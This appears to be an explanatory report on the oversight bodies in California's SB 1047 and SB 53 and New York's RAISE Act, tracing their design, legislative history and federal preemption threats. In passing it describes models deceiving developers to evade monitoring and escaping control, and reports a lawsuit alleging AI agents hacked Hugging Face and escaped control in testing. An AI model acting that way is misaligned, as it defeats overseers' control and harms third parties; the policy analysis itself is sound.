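# Public oversight bodies in California's and New York's frontier AI laws

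## Which public bodies do these laws create or put to work?

California and New York are among the first American states to legislate on the safety of the most powerful AI models, the very large general-purpose systems that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build. Their legislatures had rare disasters in mind, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The two states have proposed or enacted three different arrangements for administering these laws. A California bill of 2024 would have created a new expert board. California's 2025 law gave the work to existing state agencies. New York's law, rewritten in 2026, creates a new office inside the department that regulates banks and insurers.

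### The three measures

State senator Scott Wiener sponsored both Californian measures. The first, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), passed both houses in late August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. It would have required the developer of a very large model to be able to shut the model down completely, to write and follow a safety protocol, and to hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks or crimes, or comparably grave harm.

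Wiener's second bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), asks for less than his first. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it has been in force since January 2026. It relies on disclosure and has no shutdown requirement or yearly audit. Large developers must publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", their written procedures for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Developers must also publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. Large developers send the state an internal-use summary every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. This is a confidential summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models inside the company.

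The third measure is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which Alex Bores sponsored in the Assembly and Andrew Gounardes in the Senate. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on a rewrite, known in New York as a "chapter amendment", which she signed on 27 March 2026. The rewrite repealed the original text and replaced it with disclosure duties that closely follow SB 53. It also requires registration. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the state's costs of administering the law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), the state has already opened registration, and companies must complete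 it by that date.

### What the laws cover

SB 53 and the RAISE Act define their main terms in nearly the same words. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, such a model. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but an attorney general can seek penalties in court only against large ones.

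SB 1047 used the same computing threshold to define a "covered model", but it also required a training cost of more than $100 million and had no revenue test. A start-up with rich investors and no sales would have had the full set of duties if it trained a covered model.

"Catastrophic risk" has a precise meaning in the two enacted laws. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

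- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage, and neither law covers risks from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form.

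Developers must report four kinds of events, called critical safety incidents. The first is theft of, tampering with or unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make the model work), if death or bodily injury results. The second is actual harm from a catastrophic risk. The third is loss of control of a model, if it causes death or bodily injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This last kind excludes behavior during a test meant to provoke it.

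Because of the injury condition, a loss of control that injures nobody is not reportable as such under either state's law. It would have to qualify under another heading, most plausibly deception of the developer. In November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a series of intrusions by its experimental AI agents, including a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 1047 had a broader definition that did not require an injury. Its "artificial intelligence safety incident" was any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm through, for example, a model acting on its own other than at a user's request, or the escape of its weights.

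### A board, an office and an added duty

An independent board is a group of appointees who make decisions together. A legislature can reserve seats for people with particular knowledge and divide the appointments among several politicians, which makes it harder for any one official to control the board's decisions. SB 1047 would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models inside the Government Operations Agency (GovOps), a cabinet-level agency that handles much of the state's internal administration. The board would have been only partly independent. The bill separated it from the California Department of Technology and forbade members to take instructions, but whoever appointed a member could have removed that member at will.

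New York placed a new office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), inside the Department of Financial Services (DFS), an existing regulator with long experience supervising large companies. DIGIT reports to the department's superintendent. It can use the department's lawyers and routines from its first day, but it has to compete with banks and insurers for the superintendent's attention.

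Giving a new duty to an existing agency creates no new body at all. Under SB 53 the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates California's response to fires and earthquakes, must now take in reports about AI as well. The Department of Technology, which SB 1047 had kept at arm's length from the board, has to advise the Legislature every year on whether the law's definitions still fit the technology, starting by 1 January 2027. Such duties are quick to assign. The risk is that they end up near the bottom of the list at an agency with plenty of other work. (SB 53 also provides for a consortium within GovOps to plan a public computing cluster, CalCompute, but the consortium has no part in overseeing developers.)

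### Who does which job

Oversight of this sort involves four jobs. The first is writing rules. A statute sets the broad duties, and an agency with rulemaking power adds binding detail, usually faster than a legislature can pass another bill. The second is receiving reports, which means running a secure channel, reading what arrives and protecting what is confidential. The third is checking compliance, which means finding out by inspection or audit whether a company does what its published documents say, without relying on what the company chooses to send. The fourth is taking companies that break the law to court.

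A legislature may have good reasons to assign rulemaking and litigation to different bodies. The attorney general is a natural choice for litigation because the office is the state's lawyer and already has trial staff, while writing rules on AI requires technical knowledge that trial lawyers seldom have. Some legislators also dislike letting one agency both write the rules and punish those who break them. Using an existing agency for one of the jobs saves money.

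| Measure | Writing rules | Receiving reports | Checking compliance | Going to court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | GovOps, with approval by the Board of Frontier Models | Attorney General | No public body; private auditors hired by the developer | Attorney General |
| SB 53 (California, in force) | Nobody in general; Cal OES may recognize equivalent federal reporting rules, and the Department of Technology recommends new definitions | Cal OES; Attorney General for warnings from developers' employees | Nobody | Attorney General |
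| RAISE Act (New York, from 1 January 2027) | DIGIT | DIGIT | Nobody, beyond DIGIT's policing of registration | Attorney General |

Because the work is split, agencies have to pass information to one another. Under SB 1047, incident reports would have gone straight to the official who could sue. Under SB 53, they go to Cal OES, which may forward them to other state agencies but does not have to. New York's law goes slightly further by requiring DIGIT to consider sending reports to the Attorney General, as appropriate.

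The column for checking compliance has the fewest entries. Neither enacted law gives any public body a duty to inspect or audit developers. Even SB 1047 would have left compliance checks to private firms, though the Attorney General could have demanded the unredacted audit reports and GovOps would have set binding audit standards. DIGIT can impose fines on its own after a hearing, but only for registration violations (a missing or false disclosure statement, or an unpaid bill). California may be moving to fill its gap by another route. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) notes that in September 2026 Newsom ordered officials to speed up a new system for independent safety audits of AI models.

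The two attorneys general can also do more than the table suggests, because they have powers that predate these laws. Bonta's office used subpoenas to investigate the OpenAI incidents. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state's lawsuit accuses the company of obstructing that investigation, so by Bonta's account the subpoenas yielded few documents. In New York, Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit (ASSET) on 17 November 2026. StateScoop reports that it will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and lend technical expertise to investigations across James's office. Its brief also includes online scams, chatbots that talk with suicidal users, and AI-generated intimate images.

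### The federal threat

A federal decision could end the work of all these state bodies. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. A president can direct federal agencies but cannot repeal a state's statute, so StateScoop overstates the order's effect when it describes it as banning states from enforcing their AI laws. The order's main tool is a Justice Department task force whose job is to sue states over these laws, for instance on the ground that they interfere with interstate commerce. Only a court ruling or an act of Congress could stop the work of Cal OES or DIGIT.

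The order does not seem to have deterred legislatures much. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that more states were regulating AI six months later. The administration has also turned its attention to laws of a different type. In July, Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) covered a federal proposal that singled out Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which Colorado had by then repealed.

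Press reports up to mid-November 2026 show no Justice Department suit over SB 53 or the RAISE Act. StateScoop's coverage of the federal dispute mentions none, and it treats 1 January as the start date of New York's law. The lack of press reports is fairly weak evidence, and the department could still sue once New York begins enforcement. The department announced another AI task force in November, but *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes a different assignment for it, which is to coordinate the department's own criminal and civil cases involving AI.

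Congress is the larger danger to the state bodies, because a federal statute could displace both laws at once. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* quotes the draft as barring states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", a description that SB 53 and the RAISE Act seem to fit. The draft would put duties on catastrophic risk into federal law instead. In September *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report of a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws and would let the federal government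 block unsafe models.

Neither draft seems to have got far. At the end of September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described Congress as unlikely to act on AI's dangers before the November elections. In mid-November, StateScoop still described the Great American AI Act, apparently the formal name of the Obernolte–Trahan proposal, as an unintroduced discussion draft. James had earlier joined a bipartisan coalition against federal limits on state AI safeguards, and in June a group of state lawmakers wrote to Congress to oppose this draft in particular.

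SB 53 states that it does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. The RAISE Act has no such provision, but this makes little practical difference because the US Constitution gives valid federal law priority anyway. A three-year bar on enforcement would probably leave Cal OES and DIGIT in existence but unable to compel developers to send them anything. The attorneys general might keep more of their power. The title page of Bonta's complaint against OpenAI cites California's general statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance, which a ban on laws that target AI development might not cover.

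## What was the Board of Frontier Models, and why was it never set up?

For its first four months, SB 1047 provided for a staffed regulatory unit called the Frontier Model Division. Legislators added the Board of Frontier Models in June 2024 to supervise that unit, then removed the division in August and kept the board. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, fifteen months before the board's first members would have taken their seats.

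### From a division to a board

Senator Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. By 20 March, the bill placed the division inside the California Department of Technology, which normally approves and oversees the state's own computer projects. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, describes the division as the state's central body for overseeing frontier models. Developers would have sent it their safety protocols, certificates of compliance and incident reports. The division would have reviewed the certificates, published anonymized incident reports, accredited private auditors and advised the Attorney General on possible violations. It would also have run confidential meetings where developers could compare ways of managing risk without breaking antitrust law, drafted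 jury instructions for lawsuits by people a model had injured, and appointed a committee to tell the governor when AI might justify a state of emergency.

The division's guidance would have been close to binding, because the March text required developers to incorporate all "covered guidance", which included anything the division published. But the division would have had no power to inspect anyone. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, supported the bill but wanted it either to let the division audit developers or to require audits by firms the division had certified. The Senate Judiciary Committee agreed that independent audits might be critical, given how technical the work was, and wanted the state to build up the division's resources. The Legislature eventually took up the institute's second option.

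The board resulted from that decision. For a hearing on 18 June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) proposed that the division accredit the auditors, whom developers would now have to use, and that from 2027 it be able to change how much computing made a model a "covered model". The committee saw that these powers would let the division decide which companies the law covered and how strictly it bound them. It therefore put a board of five over the division, hoping that a mix of perspectives would keep the work fair. The governor would have appointed one member each from academia, the AI industry and the open-source community (developers who publish their models for others to use and modify). The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would have appointed one each. The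 committee also moved the division from the Department of Technology to GovOps, without giving a reason.

The June draft came closest to requiring state approval for new models. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model. The committee insisted that the bill created no licensing regime. Although no official would have judged the models themselves, the division would have decided which auditors' certificates counted.

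That arrangement lasted about two weeks. The next version of SB 1047, formally the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), came out on 3 July and replaced the certificate with a yearly audit. The division was left to publish advice on how to conduct the audit. The board stayed in the bill, although one of the two powers that had prompted it was gone. The division's guidance was also weaker, since developers now only had to "consider" it.

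### What the August amendments took away

Wiener made another large set of changes on 15 August, as the bill left the Assembly Appropriations Committee. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, presented them as a response to talks with industry, academics and open-source developers. The Fund was one of the bill's three sponsors (in California, outside groups that promote a bill). MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* called the loss of the division the biggest change.

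| Task | March 2024 | July 2024 (division under the board) | Final bill, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving protocols, compliance statements and incident reports | Division | Division | Attorney General |
| Publishing anonymized incident reports | Division | Division | Nobody |
| Advising the Attorney General on violations | Division | Division | Nobody |
| Advising the governor on AI emergencies | Committee chosen by the division | Committee chosen by the division | Nobody |
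| Setting the computing threshold | Legislature | Division, from 2027 | GovOps, with the board's approval, from 2027 |
| Setting standards for private auditors | Division, by accreditation | Division, by guidance | GovOps, by binding rules, with the board's approval |
| Writing guidance for developers | Division | Division | GovOps, with the board's approval |

GovOps took over writing the rules and the Attorney General took over the paperwork, but several of the board's jobs were dropped. The Attorney General would have received all the incident reports without a specialist unit to interpret them. The public would have lost the anonymized reports. The redacted safety protocols and audit reports that developers would have had to publish would have partly made up for this. Open-source developers lost an advisory committee that was to write guidelines for testing open models and advise on tax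 credits for the people who make them.

The August text did toughen the audit requirements. It made the rules for auditors binding and moved the first audits up from 2028 to 2026.

### The board in the final bill

By the time the two houses passed the bill, on 28 and 29 August, the board had grown from five seats to nine. Under the California Legislature's final text the governor would have filled five of them, each subject to confirmation by the Senate:

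- a member of the open-source community
- a member of the AI industry
- an expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- an expert in AI safety
- an expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure

The Speaker of the Assembly would have chosen two academics with expertise in AI. The Senate Rules Committee would have chosen the last two members, and the bill required no particular background for them. None of these four would have needed confirmation.

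In the June version, the board had five seats, and each of the governor's three appointees was to represent a constituency. The final version expanded the board to nine seats, including three new ones for specialists in particular dangers. Industry still had one reserved seat, so its share fell from one-fifth to one-ninth.

Members would have had no fixed terms and could have served for up to eight consecutive years, unless whoever appointed them removed them sooner. The bill would have barred them from any occupation incompatible with the role and from holding a financial interest in an entity that the board regulated, when they joined and while they served. The governor could also have appointed an executive officer to run the board's administration, again with Senate confirmation, and could have dismissed that officer at any time.

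The bill separated the board from the Department of Technology, but the department is also part of GovOps, so the separation did not distance the board from the governor.

### GovOps drafts, the board approves

Starting by 1 January 2027, GovOps would have issued yearly regulations on the computing thresholds and on how auditors must work. It would also have issued guidance for developers on preventing critical harm. None of this could have taken effect until the board approved it.

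The board's only formal power was to refuse regulations; it could not write or amend them. The bill also limited the effect of a refusal by providing a fallback for each kind of regulation. If GovOps had no approved threshold in place by 2027, the original figure of 10^26 operations would have stayed in force until it did. Developers would have had to hire auditors from January 2026, a year before the first audit rules were due, and the auditors would have followed "best practices" in the meantime. A deadlocked board would therefore have left the law in force in its original form. In practice, GovOps would probably have consulted the members early to avoid a refusal, which could have given them much more influence than the bill's text suggests.

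The section that would have created the board contained no voting rule. If a simple majority had been enough, the governor's five appointees could have approved or blocked anything by themselves, and the Legislature's four would have mattered mostly when those five disagreed. GovOps, which would have written the drafts, also answers to the governor.

### The dispute over the regulator

Nearly all of the public argument in 2024 was about the division, and much of it was about its power to change the computing threshold. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote to Wiener on 2 August that the bill set no guardrails on this power and gave the division "far too much unchecked discretion" (a16z, 2024). The firm, which had investments in nearly 100 AI companies, including open-source developers, feared that the division would gradually bring start-ups under its jurisdiction.

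The claim about guardrails was wrong. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had pointed out in June, any new threshold had to reflect the scientific literature and accepted national and international standards, and had to pick out the models that posed the greatest risk. The division also could not change the separate requirement that a model cost more than $100 million to train. Still, the criteria for a new threshold were loose enough that a regulator could have used them to defend quite different numbers. a16z had also found a real gap, since a company that fine-tuned somebody else's covered model with enough computing power became a developer no matter how much it had spent. The final bill closed this gap by setting a $10 million minimum.

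Wiener (2024) had presented the same power as a reassurance in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, a letter of 1 July to the bill's two best-known critics among investors. According to Tech Brew (2024), he noted there that the division could revisit the 10^26 figure after 2027, so the state could raise it if ordinary models came to exceed it. Both sides were right about the power, since the division could raise or lower the threshold. Anthropic (2024), in a letter of 23 July to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, suggested abolishing the division and letting GovOps raise the threshold but never lower it. The Legislature gave the job to GovOps but let it move the threshold either way.

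Anthropic, which builds frontier models and would have fallen under the law, mainly objected that the new agencies might be wrong about what prevents a catastrophe. It argued that they would have a broad, vague mandate to set standards in a field without established practices, and that they lacked "firsthand experience developing frontier models". As evidence, it cited its own safety policy, which its leaders had spent months drafting and which turned out to be ambiguous in many places when the company first applied it to a product. Anthropic preferred a system of deterrence in which companies would write their own safety plans and, after a disaster, a court would weigh the quality of the plan in deciding whether the company was liable.

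Both legislative committees had already quoted a counterargument from the Center for New American Security, a Washington think tank, that waiting for concrete harm "will almost certainly result in regulation being too late". Anthropic conceded that private companies lack adequate incentives to manage these risks. Its experience with its own policy is decent evidence against writing detailed rules into a statute, but weaker evidence against having an expert body, because a body that revises its rules every year is one obvious way to keep up with changing practices.

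Anthropic (2024) wrote again on 21 August, this time to Newsom. It now thought that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It noted that the division had been removed but that GovOps had taken over some of its powers, including setting binding rules for auditors. It thought that good implementation could produce clear standards, but that bad implementation could distract audits from the core safety questions. Prescriptive rules, it added, might make sense in as little as two or three years, which is about when GovOps's first regulations would have been due. The letter discusses GovOps's powers at some length but doesn't mention the board that would have had to approve their use.

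The August text removed the division but kept the state's power to write rules, as Anthropic had noticed. From the New World, a website hostile to the bill, argued that Wiener had merely renamed the division the Board of Frontier Models, so that it was "eliminated in name only". But the bill had included both bodies since June, and unlike the division, the board would have received no reports and reviewed no certificates.

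Critics also objected to the penalties and fees that developers might face. NVCA (2024), the trade association of American venture capital firms, warned that a developer who failed to certify a model properly to the division could face prison, heavy fines and an order to shut the model down. a16z's *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha* also raised the prospect of jail. The threat of prison came from a clause that required developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. The division could not have imposed any of these penalties itself. It could only have advised the Attorney General, who would have had to persuade a court. The August amendments removed the perjury clause, as the official summaries collected in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show, and replaced the certificate with a signed statement to the Attorney General. They also ended the division's power to charge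 fees, which the *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047*, published by the free-market R Street Institute, had warned could drive companies out of the state.

A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce doubted that the state should set standards while federal bodies were developing theirs. It wanted California to wait for the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body then developing tests and guidelines for large models. Wiener replied, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, that joint action by Congress and the White House looked doubtful and that no state was better placed to act than California. The final bill partly accommodated the coalition by requiring GovOps's audit rules and guidance to be consistent with the institute's.

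Open-source developers worried more specifically that the bill would hold them responsible for copies of a model they no longer controlled. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down had caused them constant concern. The committee excluded copies outside the developer's control from this requirement and gave the open-source community a seat on its proposed board. The August version of the bill kept the seat, but by then it was one of nine votes and the advisory committee had been removed.

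### Would industry have captured the board?

A board with a seat for the AI industry looks easy to capture, meaning it could come to serve the companies it oversees. But a regulator that keeps industry people out may not understand what it regulates, which was Anthropic's complaint about the division. The board's design was an attempt to address both worries.

The warning about capture in the committee papers concerned CalCompute, the bill's planned public computing cluster. The Future of Life Institute feared that CalCompute would come to depend on donations from the companies that the bill regulated. This argument applies only partly to the board, which would not have relied on donations and would have had only one seat reserved for industry. The open-source member might well have come from a company too, and the Senate Rules Committee could have chosen anyone for its two seats. Even if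 these four members had all sided with industry, they would have been one short of a majority.

The ban on financial interests would have narrowed the field further. An employee or shareholder of a company that trained covered models could hardly have qualified, so the "member of the artificial intelligence industry" would have had to come from a company the law did not cover, or to have left a large developer and sold their shares. The ban was a strong protection against capture, but it would also have excluded many of the people with the firsthand experience that Anthropic found missing. The bill did not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the ban would have covered, for example, an academic whose laboratory relied on a grant from Google. The ban applied only while a member served, so the bill would not have stopped a member from joining a developer the week after leaving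 the board, although other state ethics laws might have.

The worry about capture seems the weaker of the two, at least if it means that industry would have outvoted everyone else. Companies would more likely have influenced the board through the governor, whom they could lobby directly and who could have removed a majority of its members at will. The worry about knowledge is harder to dismiss, because specialists on the board could have caught a bad draft from GovOps but could not have written a better one, and the amendments had removed the unit whose staff might have done so.

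### The veto

Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, reported that the veto followed staunch resistance from many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI. Newsom's stated reasons concerned the bill's scope. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) quotes his warning that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models and left out smaller, specialized ones. He also objected that it ignored whether a system runs in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data, and that it would have applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" so long as a large model performed them.

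These objections concern which models to regulate. They would apply equally to a bill that gave the same duties to an existing department, so they give no reason to think that Newsom objected to the board. According to *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* (Crouse, 2024), his office also complained that the bill fell short of a "flexible, comprehensive solution", but that too is a criticism of the bill as a whole.

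The board could not have fixed the problem Newsom described. GovOps and the board could have changed the computing thresholds each year, but only the Legislature could have lowered the cost thresholds to cover cheaper models or replaced the test based on size with one based on use.

The Legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house but did not, although the Senate had initially passed the bill 32 to 1. On the day of the veto, Newsom announced other AI measures and said he had enlisted leaders in the field to help the state.

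## Why did California's SB 53 rely on existing agencies?

SB 53 gives the state much less to do than SB 1047 would have, which probably explains most of its reliance on existing agencies. SB 1047's board would have approved GovOps's regulations and guidance. SB 53 requires neither from GovOps, so a similar board would have had nothing to approve. The choice of Cal OES to receive incident reports is harder to explain. The bill still sent them to the Attorney General in July 2025, and legislators changed this only late in its passage.

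### The working group's report

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom commissioned a report from a panel of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, led the group, which published its final report in June 2025. Legislative staff quoted the report at length in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September.

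The group recommended a system for reporting "adverse events" to build up evidence about what the models do once in use. Developers would have to report these events, and people further down the supply chain who use the models could do so voluntarily. The group also wanted developers to disclose their own risk assessments, because they know more about their models than anyone else. It cited cigarette companies, which had hidden what they knew about lung cancer, as a warning.

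The group wanted the state to be able to revise the thresholds that decide which models a law covers, and to replace computing power as the measure if it stopped being a good guide. It pointed to the European Union's AI Act, which lets the regulator consider other measures, such as a model's number of users. The act also created a scientific panel that can alert the regulator to dangerous models below the threshold.

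A standing body with expert staff would suit that kind of work, so the report could have supported another attempt at a board. But the passages the committee quoted describe what a government should be able to do without naming a Californian agency to do it. In July, Wiener cited the report to support letting the Attorney General adjust the bill's scope. By September, the committee cited it to support a version in which the Department of Technology could only give advice. The report can't have settled the choice of agency if it fitted both versions.

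### From the Attorney General to Cal OES

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. The version of 8 July was still titled "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers", which suggests that the duties to publish safety plans and report incidents were later additions. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July, shows that the bill then relied mainly on the Attorney General, who would have set up the reporting channel, reviewed the reports, updated the definition of a covered developer and taken violators to court. This was roughly the arrangement in the final 2024 version of SB 1047, which had also sent incident reports to the Attorney General.

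The committee's July amendments would have given the office more information. Starting in 2030, large developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they followed their own safety protocols. The delay was meant to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. The results would have gone to the Attorney General, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis of a later bill.

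| Task | 8 July 2025 | After the 16 July hearing | 5 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving incident reports | Attorney General | Attorney General | Cal OES |
| Receiving warnings from employees | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Receiving assessments of risk from internal use | Nobody; developers publish them | Nobody; developers publish them | Cal OES, as confidential summaries |
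| Producing a yearly anonymized summary | Nobody | Attorney General | Cal OES for incidents, Attorney General for employees' warnings |
| Auditing compliance | Nobody | Private auditors, from 2030 | Nobody |
| Keeping the definitions up to date | Attorney General, by regulation | Attorney General, by regulation | Department of Technology, by advice to the Legislature |

Legislators added the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to the bill between the July hearing and 5 September. In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed changes that had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns, including removing the audits, removing the Attorney General's power to write regulations, and keeping assessments of internal use confidential. The committee also described the transfer of incident reports to Cal OES, but didn't list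 it among these changes or explain the reason for it.

The closest thing to an official reason is a finding in the law itself. The copy in AGORA's online archive, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), states that prompt incident reports let the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" when dangerous capabilities emerge. That describes the work of an emergency office better than that of a law office.

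Two other explanations are plausible, but both are inferences. Once developers no longer had to publish their assessments of internal use, a state office had to receive the summaries in confidence, and a company might write more frankly to an emergency office than to the Attorney General, who could sue it. The governor may also have preferred an agency under his own control, since the director of Cal OES serves at his pleasure, while voters elect the Attorney General separately. There is no direct evidence that Newsom asked for the change, so the second explanation is more speculative.

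### What Cal OES does

Cal OES is the state's disaster agency. It moves fire crews, rescue teams and supplies between counties, distributes federal disaster grants, and runs a warning center that takes calls around the clock. The governor appoints its director, subject to Senate confirmation.

California's Office of Emergency Services already receives reports from private companies. For example, businesses that spill hazardous materials have to notify its warning center. Since 2015 it has led the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which gathers information about cyber threats from state agencies, utilities, universities and federal law enforcement, and sends warnings. It also works with the Highway Patrol and the state's Department of Justice in the State Threat Assessment Center, which analyzes information on terrorism and other serious threats.

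This experience fits some of the incidents that SB 53 covers. If a model attacked a power company's computers, the report would reach an office that knows the company and has dealt with such attacks, but a report that a model had deceived its developer during training would be quite new to the office.

SB 53 makes little use of Cal OES's ability to act quickly. Developers have 15 days to report an incident to the office, but if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that law enforcement may be able to respond faster and more effectively than Cal OES. In most cases Cal OES will collect reports and study them afterwards, so the Legislature doesn't seem to have chosen it mainly as a first responder.

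### How the final law divides the work

Cal OES must review every incident report from a developer, and it may review reports from members of the public. It must limit access to the internal-use summaries to staff who need them. From 1 January 2027, it must send the governor and the Legislature a yearly report with anonymized information about incidents.

The Attorney General sues violators, receives warnings from developers' employees, and produces a separate yearly report on those warnings. An employee's complaint and the company's account of the same incident could therefore go to different agencies, though either agency may pass its reports to the other.

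The Department of Technology gives yearly advice on the law's definitions, which the Legislature is free to ignore. The department must consult academics, companies, open-source developers and other government bodies. It must also consider whether companies could tell before training a model that the law would cover them, and whether outsiders could verify this. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expected the definitions to need revision because training is becoming more efficient, and developers may eventually need less computing power to train a model capable of catastrophic harm.

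GovOps hosts the CalCompute consortium, the only new appointed group in SB 53. The head of GovOps appoints eight of its 14 members, including four experts in technology and AI. The consortium exists only if the Legislature funds it, and it dissolves after delivering its plan, which is due by 1 January 2027. The law reserves no seats for AI experts in the agencies that deal with developers.

### Arguments for and against a new body

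Some of the clearest arguments about whether California needs a new oversight body date from 2026, when Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 proposed one. The version before the Assembly privacy committee on 1 July would have created a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission by July 2027, with seven members serving renewable four-year terms. The commission would have been within the new Business and Consumer Services Agency, which also houses the state's financial regulator.

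The commission would have written standards for private firms that audit AI systems. Auditors would have used a "minimum compliance standard" to check whether a system met the requirements of state law, and an "advanced safety standard" to check whether it went substantially beyond them. The commission would also have set procedures for suspending auditors and criteria for naming the best qualified ones "independent verification organizations". The standards would have been voluntary, and failing to meet one would not by itself have made a company liable.

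The governor would originally have appointed five of the seven members. Encode, an advocacy group that had co-sponsored SB 53, objected that one branch of government would have too much influence, and McNerney agreed to give one appointment each to the Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee. After that change the seats were as follows:

- two representatives of businesses that develop or use AI, one with more than 100 workers and one with fewer (governor)
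- an accountant with experience of auditing technology (governor)
- an academic who has researched AI safety (governor)
- a representative of civil society (Speaker)
- a representative of workers (Senate Rules Committee)
- the Attorney General or a delegate

The governor would have chosen a majority of the commission's members, as with the 2024 board. But the board reserved seats for specialists in weapons and infrastructure security, while most of the commission's seats were for representatives of interested groups. The draft also did not bar commission members from having a financial stake in AI companies.

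The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argued that technical requirements written into a statute may be obsolete before they take effect. A standing body could keep revising them. This argument applies fairly directly to SB 53, because any change to its definitions requires another bill. The Little Hoover Commission, which studies how California's government works, also supported SB 813 and cited its own 2024 recommendation for a central AI council. That council would have overseen the state's use of AI, so the recommendation only indirectly supports a body that oversees developers.

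The California Chamber of Commerce made the strongest argument against the commission. AI is used in medicine, finance, transport and other fields, and the Chamber doubted that any seven people could judge technical standards for all of them. It noted that established standards organizations draw on thousands of experts. The objection led the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection to suggest that McNerney give the commission more staff, perhaps by building it more fully into the existing agency. The Chamber's objection is weaker against a board that deals only with frontier models, whose most serious risks fall into a few areas. TechNet, a technology trade association, warned that California might end up with two inconsistent sets of audit rules, because legislators were negotiating other audit rules at the same time.

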